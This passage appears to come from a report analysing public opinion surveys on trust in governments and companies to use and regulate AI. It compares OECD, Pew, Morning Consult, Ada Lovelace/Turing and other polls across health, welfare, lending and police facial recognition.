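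The OECD's results for Norway seem to contradict the Melbourne study, in which at least 65% of Norwegians had moderate or high confidence in their government on AI. Much of the difference probably comes from how the surveys classify middling answers. A Norwegian who picks "moderate" counts as confident in the Melbourne figures, but the same person would count as very sceptical if she answered 5 to all six of the OECD's questions. The OECD also asks about specific outcomes, and it is easier to have moderate confidence in a government in general than to predict that it will keep people's data safe.

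### What goes with higher expectations

The OECD also ran a regression to estimate how the number of expectations a person is confident about, from 0 to 6, varies with each of their views and characteristics when the others are held constant. The regression includes every view of public governance that the survey measured, from bribery to emergency planning, along with trust in the national government and civil service, satisfaction with administrative services, knowledge of AI, education, demographic characteristics and country. Because it compares people within the same country, such as Norwegians with other Norwegians, the results concern individuals and do not explain why countries differ.

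| People compared, other things equal | Difference in expectations (out of six) |
|---|---|
| Those who think the government will regulate new technologies well, and those who do not | 0.75 |
| Those who could explain AI to others, and those who do not know what it is | 0.74 |
| Those who think the government balances the interests of present and future generations, and those who do not | 0.40 |
| Those who think their country will cut greenhouse gas emissions, and those who do not | 0.39 |
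| Those who think the government will work with business and unions on long-term problems, and those who do not | 0.38 |
| People aged 18 to 29, and people aged 50 or over | 0.35 |
| Those who think agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes, and those who do not | 0.25 |
| Men, and women | 0.21 |
| People with a post-secondary degree, and people who did not finish upper secondary school | 0.12 |

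A difference of 0.75 is about a third of the average count of 2.2, which is large for a single attitude. Self-rated knowledge of AI makes nearly the same difference. The difference associated with education is wide in the raw figures but shrinks to 0.12 in the regression, because educated people know more about AI and tend to trust the government more, and the regression counts those factors separately.

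The attitude at the top of the table is trust that the government will regulate new technologies, such as AI, so that businesses and citizens use them responsibly. Other surveys have also measured trust in government as a regulator. The six expectations are about the government's own use of AI. People who trust the government to regulate therefore also expect more of it when it uses AI itself, but this does not by itself show that a government could win acceptance for its own AI by regulating everyone else's well.

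The regression does not show that trust in regulation leads people to expect more of government AI. People who like the idea of AI in government may assume, because they like it, that the government will regulate AI well. The two questions also overlap, since both ask people to predict whether the state will behave responsibly with AI. And people who tend to choose high numbers on any scale from 0 to 10 will appear both to trust regulation and to expect a lot of government AI.

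Another possible explanation is that some people expect the government to do most things well, and the table offers some evidence for this. Confidence that the country will cut emissions goes with 0.39 more expectations, a bigger difference than for confidence in how the state handles personal data, even though cutting emissions has almost nothing to do with AI. The OECD suggests that climate and AI policy both call for coordination on hard problems, so people who trust the state with one reasonably trust it with the other, but general optimism about government would be a simpler explanation.

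Support for the party in power could produce the same pattern. In the same survey, people who had voted for a governing party were 26 points more likely than others to trust the national government. The regressions on trust in institutions control for this, but the AI regression does not. The AI regression does include trust in the national government, which will have removed some of the effect of party support, but probably not all of it.

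The OECD's *Technical details about the data collection and regression analysis* warns that significant results do not show that an attitude causes trust, and that the two probably influence each other. The warning concerns the OECD's regressions on trust in institutions, but it applies equally to its regression on AI. The AI chapter is less careful, calling trust in data handling a "small but effective lever" for improving attitudes to AI, although nobody has tested whether increasing that trust improves those attitudes.

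Even if the link were wholly causal, its effect on a country's average would be modest. If a tenth of the population changed from doubting to expecting good regulation, the average number of expectations would rise by a tenth of 0.75, from about 2.2 to 2.3. To test whether the link is causal, researchers would have to follow the same people as regulation changed, or randomly vary what respondents learn about it. The OECD first asked about government use of AI in this round, so it has no earlier answers to compare.

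### Which tasks people would hand over

According to the OECD, governments have so far concentrated AI in areas that people accept. In an earlier collection of 200 government uses, 45 concerned the design and delivery of public services, the largest group, and many people expect AI to improve services. But respondents did not rate the use of AI in specific areas of government, and someone who expects AI to tailor services may still not want it to handle her application for a disability pension.

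Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, came a little closer to asking about tasks. In November 2024 they asked online panels in the United Kingdom and Japan how far they would support AI doing "simple routine tasks", and then "complex tasks", in public administration, on a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support). The analysis covers the 987 British and 2,157 Japanese respondents who answered every question it uses. This excludes a quarter of the British sample and a sixth of the Japanese one, probably including many people without a firm view.

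| Average support (1 to 5) | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks | 2.23 | 2.75 |

People in the United Kingdom and Japan are more willing to let AI do simple tasks than complex ones, and the Japanese are more willing in both cases. Average support is above the midpoint of 3 only for simple tasks in Japan, and then only slightly. In the United Kingdom it is below the midpoint even for simple tasks, so Pickering and colleagues overstate support there when they conclude that people are "relatively open" to AI in routine administration. Japanese answers also cluster more tightly around the middle, so a habit of choosing the midpoint could explain part of the difference between the countries.

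Like the OECD, the researchers found that people who trust the government are more favourable to its use of AI. In the United Kingdom, with age, education, politics and other traits held constant, people at the top of a seven-point scale of trust in government scored about 0.8 points higher on support for using AI in simple tasks than people at the bottom. The difference fell to about 0.4 when the researchers also held constant whether people thought AI beneficial, feared it or felt able to use it. For complex tasks, it became too small to distinguish from chance. In Japan the initial difference was smaller, but more of it remained after these adjustments.

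Belief that AI has many beneficial applications made far more difference. With everything else held constant, British people who agreed most strongly that it does scored about 2.1 points higher on simple tasks than those who disagreed most strongly, and in Japan the difference was about 2.0 points. The OECD's regression includes how well people know AI but not whether they like it, so some of the effect it attributes to views of government may come from views of the technology. But controlling for belief in AI's benefits could understate the effect of trust in government, if that trust makes people see AI as beneficial.

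Pickering and colleagues did not ask about companies, so their study cannot show whether people would rather have a private firm automate the same work. They did not name any tasks, and they acknowledge that respondents may have had different things in mind. They also introduced both questions as being about AI "in politics", which may have put some people off.

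## National polls in the United States and the United Kingdom

National polls cover Americans and companies, both of which the OECD survey left out. They also allow a cleaner comparison than cross-country surveys, because respondents share a government, a press and usually a language. Even so, whether Americans trust government or companies more depends on the task in the question, which public body or company it names, and who is president.

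### The American public in 2018

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a poll that YouGov ran online in June 2018. Zhang and colleagues later used the same poll to compare the public with AI researchers. Each respondent rated their confidence in five organizations, picked at random from a list of 15, to develop AI in the best interests of the public. They then rated their confidence in five organizations from a slightly different list to manage the development and use of AI. Both questions used a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal of confidence). The averages are in *Appendix C*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where both researchers worked.

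| Body | To develop AI | To manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| US military | 1.56 | – |
| University researchers | 1.56 | – |
| "Tech companies" | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| Microsoft | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Google | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Amazon | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Apple | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| US civilian government | 1.16 | – |
| US federal government | – | 1.05 |
| US state governments | – | 1.05 |
| Facebook | 0.85 | 0.91 |

In 2018, Americans had more confidence in technology companies than in the federal government to manage AI. The companies' average score was 0.28 points higher, well beyond the sampling error of about 0.1 for a difference between two of these averages. In percentages, 41% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in technology companies and 26% in the federal government. The companies also led by 0.28 points on developing AI, although the comparison there was with the "civilian government".

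That lead depended on how the survey labeled companies and government bodies. "Tech companies" scored higher than every individual company for both tasks. The federal government scored higher than Facebook, 1.05 to 0.91. The survey took place two months after Facebook's chief executive testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy involved in a leak of users' data, but a 2017 pilot had already found unusually low confidence in the company. People trusted the military to develop AI slightly more than they trusted technology companies. A pollster who asked only about the military and Facebook would have reported that Americans trusted the state with AI far more than business.

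Zhang and Dafoe found no association between support for developing AI and trust in companies, US government bodies or international bodies. This is surprising because the Melbourne study found that confidence in institutions was part of the strongest predictor of trust in AI systems. But the two studies measured different outcomes, and a person can want AI developed without trusting the systems that exist. Zhang and Dafoe had not planned this analysis in advance. Few people in 2018 had knowingly used an AI system, so many may have answered the question about support without thinking about institutions.

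### Which of the 2026 questions measure a gap

The most quoted recent figures come from a survey of 5,119 US adults by the non-partisan Pew Research Center in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The two questions were about different tasks, so the eight-point difference does not show that people trust companies more than the government.

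Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't work, because the government question is about regulating AI and the company question is about building and deploying it. Someone who believes that companies test their products carefully and that Congress will never pass a competent law would count as trusting companies more, but might still prefer a government laboratory to a private one. The questions also use different adverbs. "Effectively" is a test of ability, and "responsibly" is closer to a test of integrity. Edelman's general scores suggest that people doubt governments most on ability, so a question about whether the government would regulate *responsibly* might have produced a smaller number.

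*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, found that 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it. Although the percentages are close, the complaints are different, and the second doesn't clearly indicate distrust. Someone who wants more regulation may have considerable faith in what the government could do, while someone with no faith in it may see no point in asking.

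In May 2026, Morning Consult, a firm that sells brand tracking to businesses, asked 1,048 US adults whether each of 16 people or bodies could be trusted to use AI responsibly. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results as net trust.

| Who would use AI | Net trust |
|---|---|
| Yourself | +16 |
| Healthcare providers and hospitals | −1 |
| Schools and universities | −3 |
| Your employer | −6 |
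| Banks and financial institutions | −7 |
| AI companies | −14 |
| Law enforcement | −16 |
| Large technology companies | −18 |
| State and local government | −22 |
| Federal government | −28 |

This comparison is fair, and net trust is 14 points higher for AI companies than for the federal government, and 10 points higher for large technology companies. Respondents had positive net trust only in themselves, so Americans on balance distrust AI companies, though less than they distrust the federal government. Differences of two or four points are too small to rank institutions in a sample of this size, and law enforcement, which is part of the state, is level with AI companies. Trust also varied widely by income. Net trust in AI companies was +11 among people in households earning $100,000 or more and −22 among those earning under $50,000.

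The question covers only deployment. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey asked about governments and companies in the same words, both as builders and as overseers of AI, but none of these 2026 polls did so for either role. A Fox News poll came closest on oversight by asking voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). The industry led only because the question split government into three options, which together drew 61%, more than twice the industry's share.

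### How far the wording moves trust in companies

Reported trust in companies can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Pew's question, at most 41% of Americans had some confidence in US companies. A 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The Quinnipiac University Poll for September 2026 asked about the leaders of AI companies, and 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in them, while 45% had none. In a survey by Anthropic, itself an AI company, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over for that survey in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing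 both their jobs and their independent*.

Some of the gap between 41% and 15% will come from the different answer scales, but the order of the results makes sense given what each question asked. "Businesses" includes the local bank that uses AI to spot fraud, while "leaders of AI companies" brings to mind a few famous executives. Anthropic's question is about who has the right to decide, which is a matter of legitimacy rather than trust. A person might rely on a chatbot every day and still think that its maker has no right to decide how society uses AI. The low figure is hard to dismiss as bias in favor of the client, since Anthropic is one of the AI companies that did badly.

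Named AI brands score much better than the industry. Morning Consult also asks every day whether people trust particular brands to do the right thing, and ten leading AI brands had average net trust of +8.5 in April 2026, shortly before "AI companies" scored −14. In 2018 the general label scored higher than the individual firms. The reversal may be partly because "tech companies" once made people think of phones and search engines, while "AI companies" now makes them think of layoffs and deepfakes. The brand scores also reflect the views of a minority, since on average 58% of people had no opinion of a given AI brand, 25% trusted it and 17% did not. People with an opinion are also more likely to be users. Laughlin reports that three quarters of Americans had no view of Anthropic or xAI, so trust in particular developers could still change a lot.

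### Party and the presidency

Pew asked its two questions in 2024, under President Joe Biden, and again in 2026, under Donald Trump. The figures are the shares of respondents with little or no confidence, and each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
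| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In 2024, Democrats doubted companies more than the government by five points. By 2026, they doubted the government more by nine points, a 14-point shift against the government relative to companies. Republicans doubted the government more in both years, though the gap narrowed by two points. The two questions concern different tasks, so the gap in either year is not a true measure of the difference in trust. But the tasks were the same in both surveys, so the change in the gap is meaningful.

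The change of president altered which party's supporters trust the government more on AI, but the national totals moved little. Doubt about companies stayed at 59% because Republicans' doubts fell while Democrats' rose. Doubt about the government rose five points overall, combining a nine-point fall among Republicans with a 20-point rise among Democrats. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of voters confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly was 39% in 2023 and 36% in January 2026, according to Fox News polling. RealClearPolling treats this as growing doubt, but three points is about the sampling error of an ordinary poll.

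In 2025, Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI but differed widely on trusting the United States to regulate it. The Pew Research Center found in June that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Pew survey that March, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the country to regulate AI (The Next Web, 2026). Trump had then been back in office for about two months, so the parties seem to have quickly switched positions on trusting the government. The results of Pew's 2026 question imply lower shares, with at most 39% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats confident. Part of the difference may be a real decline over the year, and part is probably because "the United States" is a more appealing name than "the U.S. government".

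Trust in companies changed later. In Morning Consult's tracking, Democrats' net trust in AI brands peaked at just above 12 in October 2025, nine months into Trump's term, then fell to 7.4 by April 2026. Republicans stayed near 18. Laughlin links the fall to bad news in late 2025 about layoffs, chatbots and mental health, and deepfakes. Republicans could read the same news, so the explanation must also involve party. Democrats may have come to associate AI companies with an administration that promotes them. The Washington Times (2026), reporting the Axios Harris ranking of company reputations, describes the same divergence since 2024, with Republicans warming to AI companies and Democrats left with "almost no favorable view" of them. That overstates Democrats' distrust, since their net trust in AI brands was still positive in April and about a third of them may have had some confidence in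 companies in Pew's survey.

If trust in companies is becoming partisan, it is a poor baseline for measuring changes in trust in the government. The 14-point swing among Democrats may even understate the new president's effect, since some of their growing doubt about companies could have the same cause.

Party loyalty does not explain all the doubt. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, summarises a poll of 2,140 adults in late September by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. The poll found that 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would do a better job, 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. About eight in ten adults still wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

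### The United Kingdom: "the government" and "the NHS"

British attitudes to AI products are similar to American ones but slightly less trusting. Morning Consult put net trust in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, at +11 in the United Kingdom and +18 in the United States. Age divides the British more, with ChatGPT scoring +26 among people aged 30 to 44 and −7 among those aged 65 and over. Its British score rose by nearly five points in the year to April 2026, while its American score fell by one.

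British respondents were among the more sceptical about the state in the OECD survey, but its questions about "government agencies" could cover a hospital, a tax office and a police force, so people who like one and fear another have to average their views. In the Melbourne study, people in advanced economies had much more confidence in healthcare institutions than in government. The British probably make a similar distinction between the National Health Service (NHS) and "the government", although the NHS is part of the state.

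One plausible explanation for high trust in the NHS is that people see it as theirs because it is publicly owned. That can't be the whole reason, because Americans have no national health service, yet their healthcare providers, many of them private, score 27 points above the federal government in the Morning Consult table. High trust in the NHS would therefore be weak evidence that people like the state to run AI, since some of that trust would probably go to any hospital.

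Trust also depends on what the AI is for. Respondents asked about "the NHS" know roughly what the AI would do, while those asked about "the government" have to guess, and may think of benefit checks or facial recognition. Americans are more hopeful about AI in medicine than in other areas. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 43% expected AI to do more good than harm in healthcare and 45% expected more harm, but in education only 27% expected more good and 64% expected more harm. Any advantage the NHS has may therefore come partly from its link to medicine, in which case it would shrink if a question named the same task for both, such as storing medical records.

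People also have a different relationship with the NHS than with other parts of government. Patients can see a nurse's goodwill more easily than claimants can see a fraud investigator's, and the NHS uses little of the state's power to coerce. People meet NHS staff in person, whereas most know ministers only from the news.

Party loyalty may also affect British answers. People in Britain often call the party in power "the government", so a Conservative asked about it under Labour may answer a question about Labour, whereas "the NHS" means the same institution whichever party wins. If party loyalty matters as much as the Pew figures suggest, British ratings of "the government" on AI should move in opposite directions among Labour and Conservative voters whenever power changes, and ratings of the NHS should barely move. Pollsters could check this by publishing both ratings by party before and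 after an election. The results would also show how much of the gap between the two ratings reflects views of the institutions and how much reflects views of the prime minister at the time.

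## Surveys about particular uses: health and welfare

People asked about "AI" in general have to think of their own example, and a medical scan leads to a different answer than a self-driving car. The ONS, Britain's official statistics office, mentions both before asking people whether AI will benefit them. In its latest results, 36% agreed that it would, 27% disagreed and 37% neither agreed nor disagreed. Someone who welcomes the scans but fears the cars could reasonably give a neutral answer. The share who disagreed has risen from 20% in August 2025, but the results don't show which uses put people off.

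Public attitudes to AI vary with its use. In Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI*, a 2025 survey of 3,727 British adults, people were fairly open to AI that tailors staff training (40% comfortable) but not to AI that monitors employees for performance reviews (56% uncomfortable). An employer would run both systems, so the purpose must matter. *UK Compass* reports that 69% of UK adults were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited, yet people were positive on balance about AI in five of 18 areas, including health care.

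For the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, researchers asked people to choose between pairs of AI applications with different risks and benefits. The application itself generally influenced the choice more than the risks or benefits did. People particularly liked AI that detects cancer or finds people who need financial support, and disliked AI that marks homework or predicts whether a borrower will repay. Biały and colleagues similarly found across many studies that people support AI that seems to add to human ability and doubt AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties.

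When a survey names a use that few people have heard of, most respondents first learn about it from the questionnaire, so a few words of description can determine their answers.

### How the Ada and Turing survey works

The fullest British evidence on specific uses of AI comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies that study data and AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports their second joint survey, of 3,513 UK residents. NatCen, a social research organisation, carried out the fieldwork in October and November 2024, as described in its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* It invited 5,650 members of its panel, and 62% took part.

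NatCen recruits its panel from earlier surveys that chose people at random, so people cannot volunteer for it as they can for many online panels. It also interviewed 222 people by telephone, including some who do not use the internet. The sample should therefore contain fewer technology enthusiasts than the Melbourne sample. Some bias may remain, because the 62% counts only people who had already agreed to join the panel.

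The researchers surveyed extra people with low incomes or few digital skills, and extra Black and Asian people, then weighted the answers to match the UK population. Everyone answered questions about all eight uses: cancer scans, welfare eligibility, loan repayment, facial recognition in policing, large language models such as ChatGPT, mental health chatbots, robotic care assistants and driverless cars.

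Respondents rated how beneficial they thought each use was, from "not at all" to "very", and separately how much it concerned them. A person's net benefit score is their benefit rating minus their concern rating, and the published figure is the average of these scores. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) uses the same data and gives the score's range as −3 to +3. If the four answers count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, a person who finds a use very beneficial (3) and is not very concerned (1) scores +2.

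A score of zero could come from someone who sees great benefit and great danger, or from someone who sees neither. The shares of people who see benefit and who feel concern are therefore worth reading alongside the score.

### Health

Cancer scans had the highest score of the eight uses, at 1.34, and 86% of people thought them beneficial. They scored 1.58 in the first survey, which covered 17 uses and was reported in *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2023). Belief in the benefits of most uses hardly changed between the surveys, while concern grew. A fall of 0.24 would result if about a quarter of people moved one step up the concern scale, for example from "not very" to "fairly" concerned. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats such changes as indicative only, because the two samples differed and the first survey left out Northern Ireland.

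While 85% of respondents expected the scans to detect cancer earlier, only 46% expected AI to predict the risk of cancer more accurately than a doctor would. Some 64% worried that doctors would rely on it too heavily, slightly more than the 60% who worried that welfare officers would.

Two other uses in care scored much lower. Robotic care assistants, which would do physical tasks in hospitals and nursing homes, scored −0.07, and 82% of people worried that patients would miss out on human contact. Mental health chatbots scored −0.56, nearly two points below cancer scans.

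In a survey of 47 countries by Gillespie and colleagues, 52% of respondents randomly assigned to read about health AI were willing to trust it, compared with 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI and 42% for AI in hiring and promotion. Health AI ranked first in 42 of the countries. Only about 250 people in each country read each description, so the ranking in any one country is uncertain. But if people trusted all four equally, health AI would rank first by chance in about 12 countries.

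The descriptions may have given health AI a slight advantage. Respondents read that it is used "to improve the diagnosis of disease", which assumes that it works. The hiring description mentioned predicting which employees will quit, which few employees would welcome. None of the four descriptions covered welfare, so the Melbourne study cannot show where benefit claims would rank.

Gillespie and colleagues say health probably leads because better diagnosis benefits people directly and because people in most countries trust medical professionals. If the second reason is right, people who accept AI in a public hospital may be trusting the doctor rather than the state that pays for the hospital.

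If trust in the state explained health AI's lead, health AI should lead mainly where public bodies run the hospitals and people trust their government. The 47 countries surveyed include Britain, Denmark and Norway, where most hospitals are public, and Belgium, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, where most are private. Health AI leads in all but five of the 47, so it must lead in at least two of these seven countries with mostly private hospitals, though this is a weak test.

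Health AI comes first in all but five countries, so it must come first in at least eight of the 13 where at least half of people have low confidence in their government on AI. The Morning Consult poll fits this pattern, since Americans trust healthcare providers with AI far more than they trust the federal government with it.

These comparisons are evidence against trust in the state as the main reason that health ranks first, but they do not prove that trust in doctors is the reason. Health could also rank first in nearly every country because people everywhere want cancer found early. British scores were low for chatbots and care robots, which could take over a professional's work, whereas a doctor still makes the decision after a scan. This suggests that people want a professional in charge, but the scores could also differ because most people value an early diagnosis more than a chat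 or help getting out of bed.

Reports differ on whether a cancer scan counts as AI run by the state. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls welfare eligibility the only public-sector use among the eight uses it covers. Sippy and colleagues also count cancer scans and mental health chatbots, although the two reports have two authors in common. Respondents may also be unsure, and those who think of a scan as the hospital's or the doctor's will not be judging the government when they answer.

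### Welfare

Only 18% of UK residents had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, the main payment for people of working age with low incomes. This was the lowest figure for any of the eight uses, compared with 93% for driverless cars. About four in five respondents therefore formed their view of welfare AI while filling in the questionnaire.

People who had heard of welfare AI were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns, when demographic traits and general views of technology were held constant. The same was true of most other uses. Unfamiliarity may therefore add to people's doubts, though people who like the idea of automated services may also be more likely to hear about them.

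Concern about welfare AI rose from 44% in the first survey to 59% in the second, while 47% thought it beneficial. NatCen calls this the sharpest rise among the six uses that appeared in both surveys. Part of the rise reflects a general trend, since concern about other uses also grew. Worry about data security accounts for some of the rest, since the share who thought welfare AI would make personal information less safe rose from 19% to 33%. Black respondents were more concerned than the public as a whole, at 71%.

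People on low incomes are the most likely to have an algorithm check their welfare claims, and they are also more wary of AI. Low income here means a household income of £1,500 or less a month, adjusted for household size. Most people in this group said they were struggling financially or just getting by. Their net benefit scores were lower than those of people with higher incomes for most of the eight uses, even after controlling for age, sex, education, ethnicity, digital skills and awareness.

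The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that people on low incomes may fear unfair decisions about welfare benefits or loans. That fear would explain their doubts about those two uses, but not why they were less likely than the general public to see robotic care assistants as beneficial (48% against 55%). A wider belief that new technology mostly helps other people could explain both findings. The statistical model included income but not whether a person claims benefits, so it cannot separate claimants' fear of a wrong decision from a general doubt about technology.

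Outside Britain, the best evidence on benefit claims comes from the OECD's 2024 Risks That Matter survey, which Thomas describes as covering 27,000 people in 27 member countries. Frey and Thomas's *Smarter social protection for stronger social protection* reports how people responded to two statements about government AI.

| Statement, paraphrased | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants are better off if AI helps governments handle and approve their applications | 40% | 25% |
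| The government can be trusted with personal data that it gathers using digital tools and AI | 32% | 37% |

The OECD (2025) calls public support for this use "tepid", and Frey and Thomas describe many people as sceptical. Yet supporters outnumber opponents by 15 points, and 30% neither agree nor disagree. The survey's wording probably raised support, because it mentions approving applications but not refusing them or looking for fraud. People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them.

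Agreement that AI is good for claimants may reflect people's views of the current service more than their trust in government. Only 28% of people thought that applying for benefits would be simple and quick, so many may expect software to be an improvement. Slightly more people distrusted governments to protect their data than trusted them to do so. Confidence was somewhat higher, at 44%, that governments would use AI to assess claims only when it was safe and trustworthy to do so. As in the OECD's later survey on trust, people are more likely to expect a better service than to believe that the state will protect their data.

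### Benefit claims and loan applications

In the Ada and Turing survey, using AI to predict whether loan applicants will repay had a positive net benefit score, while using it to assess welfare eligibility had a negative one. In both uses, software helps judge a person's finances from personal records, and a mistake can cost that person money. However, companies do most lending, while the state decides who gets benefits.

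Respondents also picked the benefits and worries that they associated with each use from nearly identical lists.

| What people expected of the AI | Welfare (%) | Loans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Benefits* | | |
| Faster decisions or applications | 52 | 58 |
| More accurate than staff | 23 | 30 |
| Less likely than staff to discriminate | 39 | 44 |
| Saves money on staff | 43 | 36 |
| *Worries* | | |
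| Less accurate than staff | 35 | 25 |
| Less able than staff to consider individual circumstances | 60 | 59 |
| Staff will rely on it too heavily | 60 | 57 |
| Hard to understand how it reached a decision | 54 | 54 |
| Hard to know who is responsible for a mistake | 52 | 48 |
| Could share personal information with third parties | 47 | 47 |
| Makes personal information less safe | 33 | 36 |

Most worries are nearly the same whether a bank or a benefits office uses software to judge applicants. In both cases people fear that it will ignore their circumstances, so these worries are about being judged by a computer. People do not appear to trust the state less than banks with their data, since the privacy figures are equal or slightly better for welfare.

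The largest difference between welfare and loans is in expected accuracy. For welfare, people who expected AI to be less accurate than staff outnumbered those who expected it to be more accurate by 12 points. For loans, those who expected it to be more accurate led by 5 points. This could mean that people expect governments to buy worse software. Because the question compares AI with the staff it would assist, it could also mean that people think welfare officers judge cases better than bankers do, or that a disability claim is harder to reduce to numbers than a credit history.

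Political views also affect the comparison. Sippy and colleagues divided people into thirds on two standard scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, and compared the two outer thirds on each.

| Net benefit score | Cancer scans | Loans | Welfare | Loans minus welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Right | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Libertarian | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
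| Authoritarian | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

All four groups rated loan scoring above welfare eligibility, but the gap was small among people with right-wing or authoritarian views. It was wider on the left, where support for the welfare state is usually strongest, so a general dislike of the state probably does not explain the difference between left and right. People on the left seem to worry about how the AI would treat claimants. Among them, 43% expected it to be less accurate than welfare officers, compared with 28% on the right, and 23% expected more discrimination, compared with 8%. Distrust of the state fits the wider gap among libertarians better, and Sippy and colleagues suggest that libertarians fear a more heavy-handed government.

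Sippy and colleagues conclude that public-sector uses may divide people politically more than consumer products do. Their figures fit another pattern at least as well, in which the most divisive uses are those where AI helps an institution, public or private, judge or identify someone. Left and right differ by 0.8 points on welfare, by 0.5 on loans, and widely on facial recognition in policing, but by only 0.1 on cancer scans, which Sippy and colleagues count as a public-sector use.

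In the British government's choice exercise, people likewise liked AI that finds those in need of financial support and disliked AI that scores borrowers. A benefits office could use much the same records to find people who are missing out on payments or to pick out claims to refuse. Someone who likes the first use and fears the second would trust the office more or less depending on the use.

The task therefore appears to matter more than the operator. In the four political groups, cancer scans scored 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than welfare eligibility, although the British state pays for most of both. Loan scoring, which companies mostly run, scored only 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than welfare eligibility. Even that gap may not reflect distrust of the state, because a refused borrower can try another lender while a refused claimant may have nowhere else to go. A low opinion of banks could also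 have lowered the score for loans, making the state's disadvantage look smaller. To separate these effects, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change only who runs the system.

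## Surveys about particular uses: policing and defence

People in Britain like police facial recognition much more than automated benefit checks. This suggests that they don't distrust state AI mainly because the state can coerce them. If they did, they should like its use by police officers and soldiers less than its use in benefit checks.

### Police facial recognition in Britain

Facial recognition software compares a face on camera with stored photographs, such as those of wanted people. In the second survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, police use of it had an average net benefit score of 1.17, the highest after cancer scans. In the same survey, 39% of people were concerned about police use, compared with 59% for welfare checks. Since 90% of respondents had already heard of the technology, few are likely to have formed their view while filling in the questionnaire.

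Most people probably imagine police using cameras to look for somebody else, whereas many can imagine claiming a benefit themselves. The results by ethnicity fit that explanation. Among Black people, 57% were concerned about police use and 66% worried about false accusations. Among Asian people, the figures were 52% and 62%. Of the public as a whole, 54% worried about false accusations. Black and Asian people have grounds for concern. The survey report cites research in which such software classified white men's faces more accurately than those of darker-skinned women.

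Since 54% of the public worried about false accusations but only 39% were concerned about the technology overall, at least 15% had this worry but were not concerned overall. A risk of wrongful arrest is easier to accept if it falls mainly on other people, but some may have judged that catching more criminals was worth the risk.

A national average can hide how a minority feels because the minority barely affects it. About 4% of the UK population is Black. If every Black person who is not concerned became concerned, the national figure would rise from 39% to just under 41%, a change that a survey of this size could hardly distinguish from chance. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people would include about 40 Black respondents, too few to estimate their opinion to within 15 points. This survey could detect the difference only because the researchers surveyed extra Black and Asian people. Measuring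 minority opinion matters for legitimacy as well as accuracy, because police need the cooperation of the people they stop most often, and a comfortable national majority is little evidence that they have it.

### Police and companies compared

The second Ada and Turing survey asked only about police use of facial recognition. In 2019 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about several users of the technology. It found that 56% trusted law enforcement agencies to use it responsibly, compared with 36% for technology companies and 18% for advertisers. Trust in the police varied by race, at 61% among white adults and 43% among Black adults. At about the same time, Genia Kostka and colleagues surveyed people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that acceptance of facial recognition was highest in China and lowest in Germany.

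Americans have since lost confidence in both the police and technology companies. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 adults, asked about confidence in a list of institutions without mentioning AI. It found that 45% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the police, down from 53% in 2019, and 20% had that much confidence in large technology companies, down from 32% in 2020. The table gives the share with this level of confidence.

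| Confidence in (%) | All | White | Non-white | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The military | 61 | 66 | 54 | 88 | 61 | 42 |
| The police | 45 | 51 | 35 | 75 | 40 | 31 |
| The presidency | 27 | 33 | 18 | 74 | 20 | 4 |
| Large technology companies | 20 | 18 | 23 | 29 | 19 | 13 |

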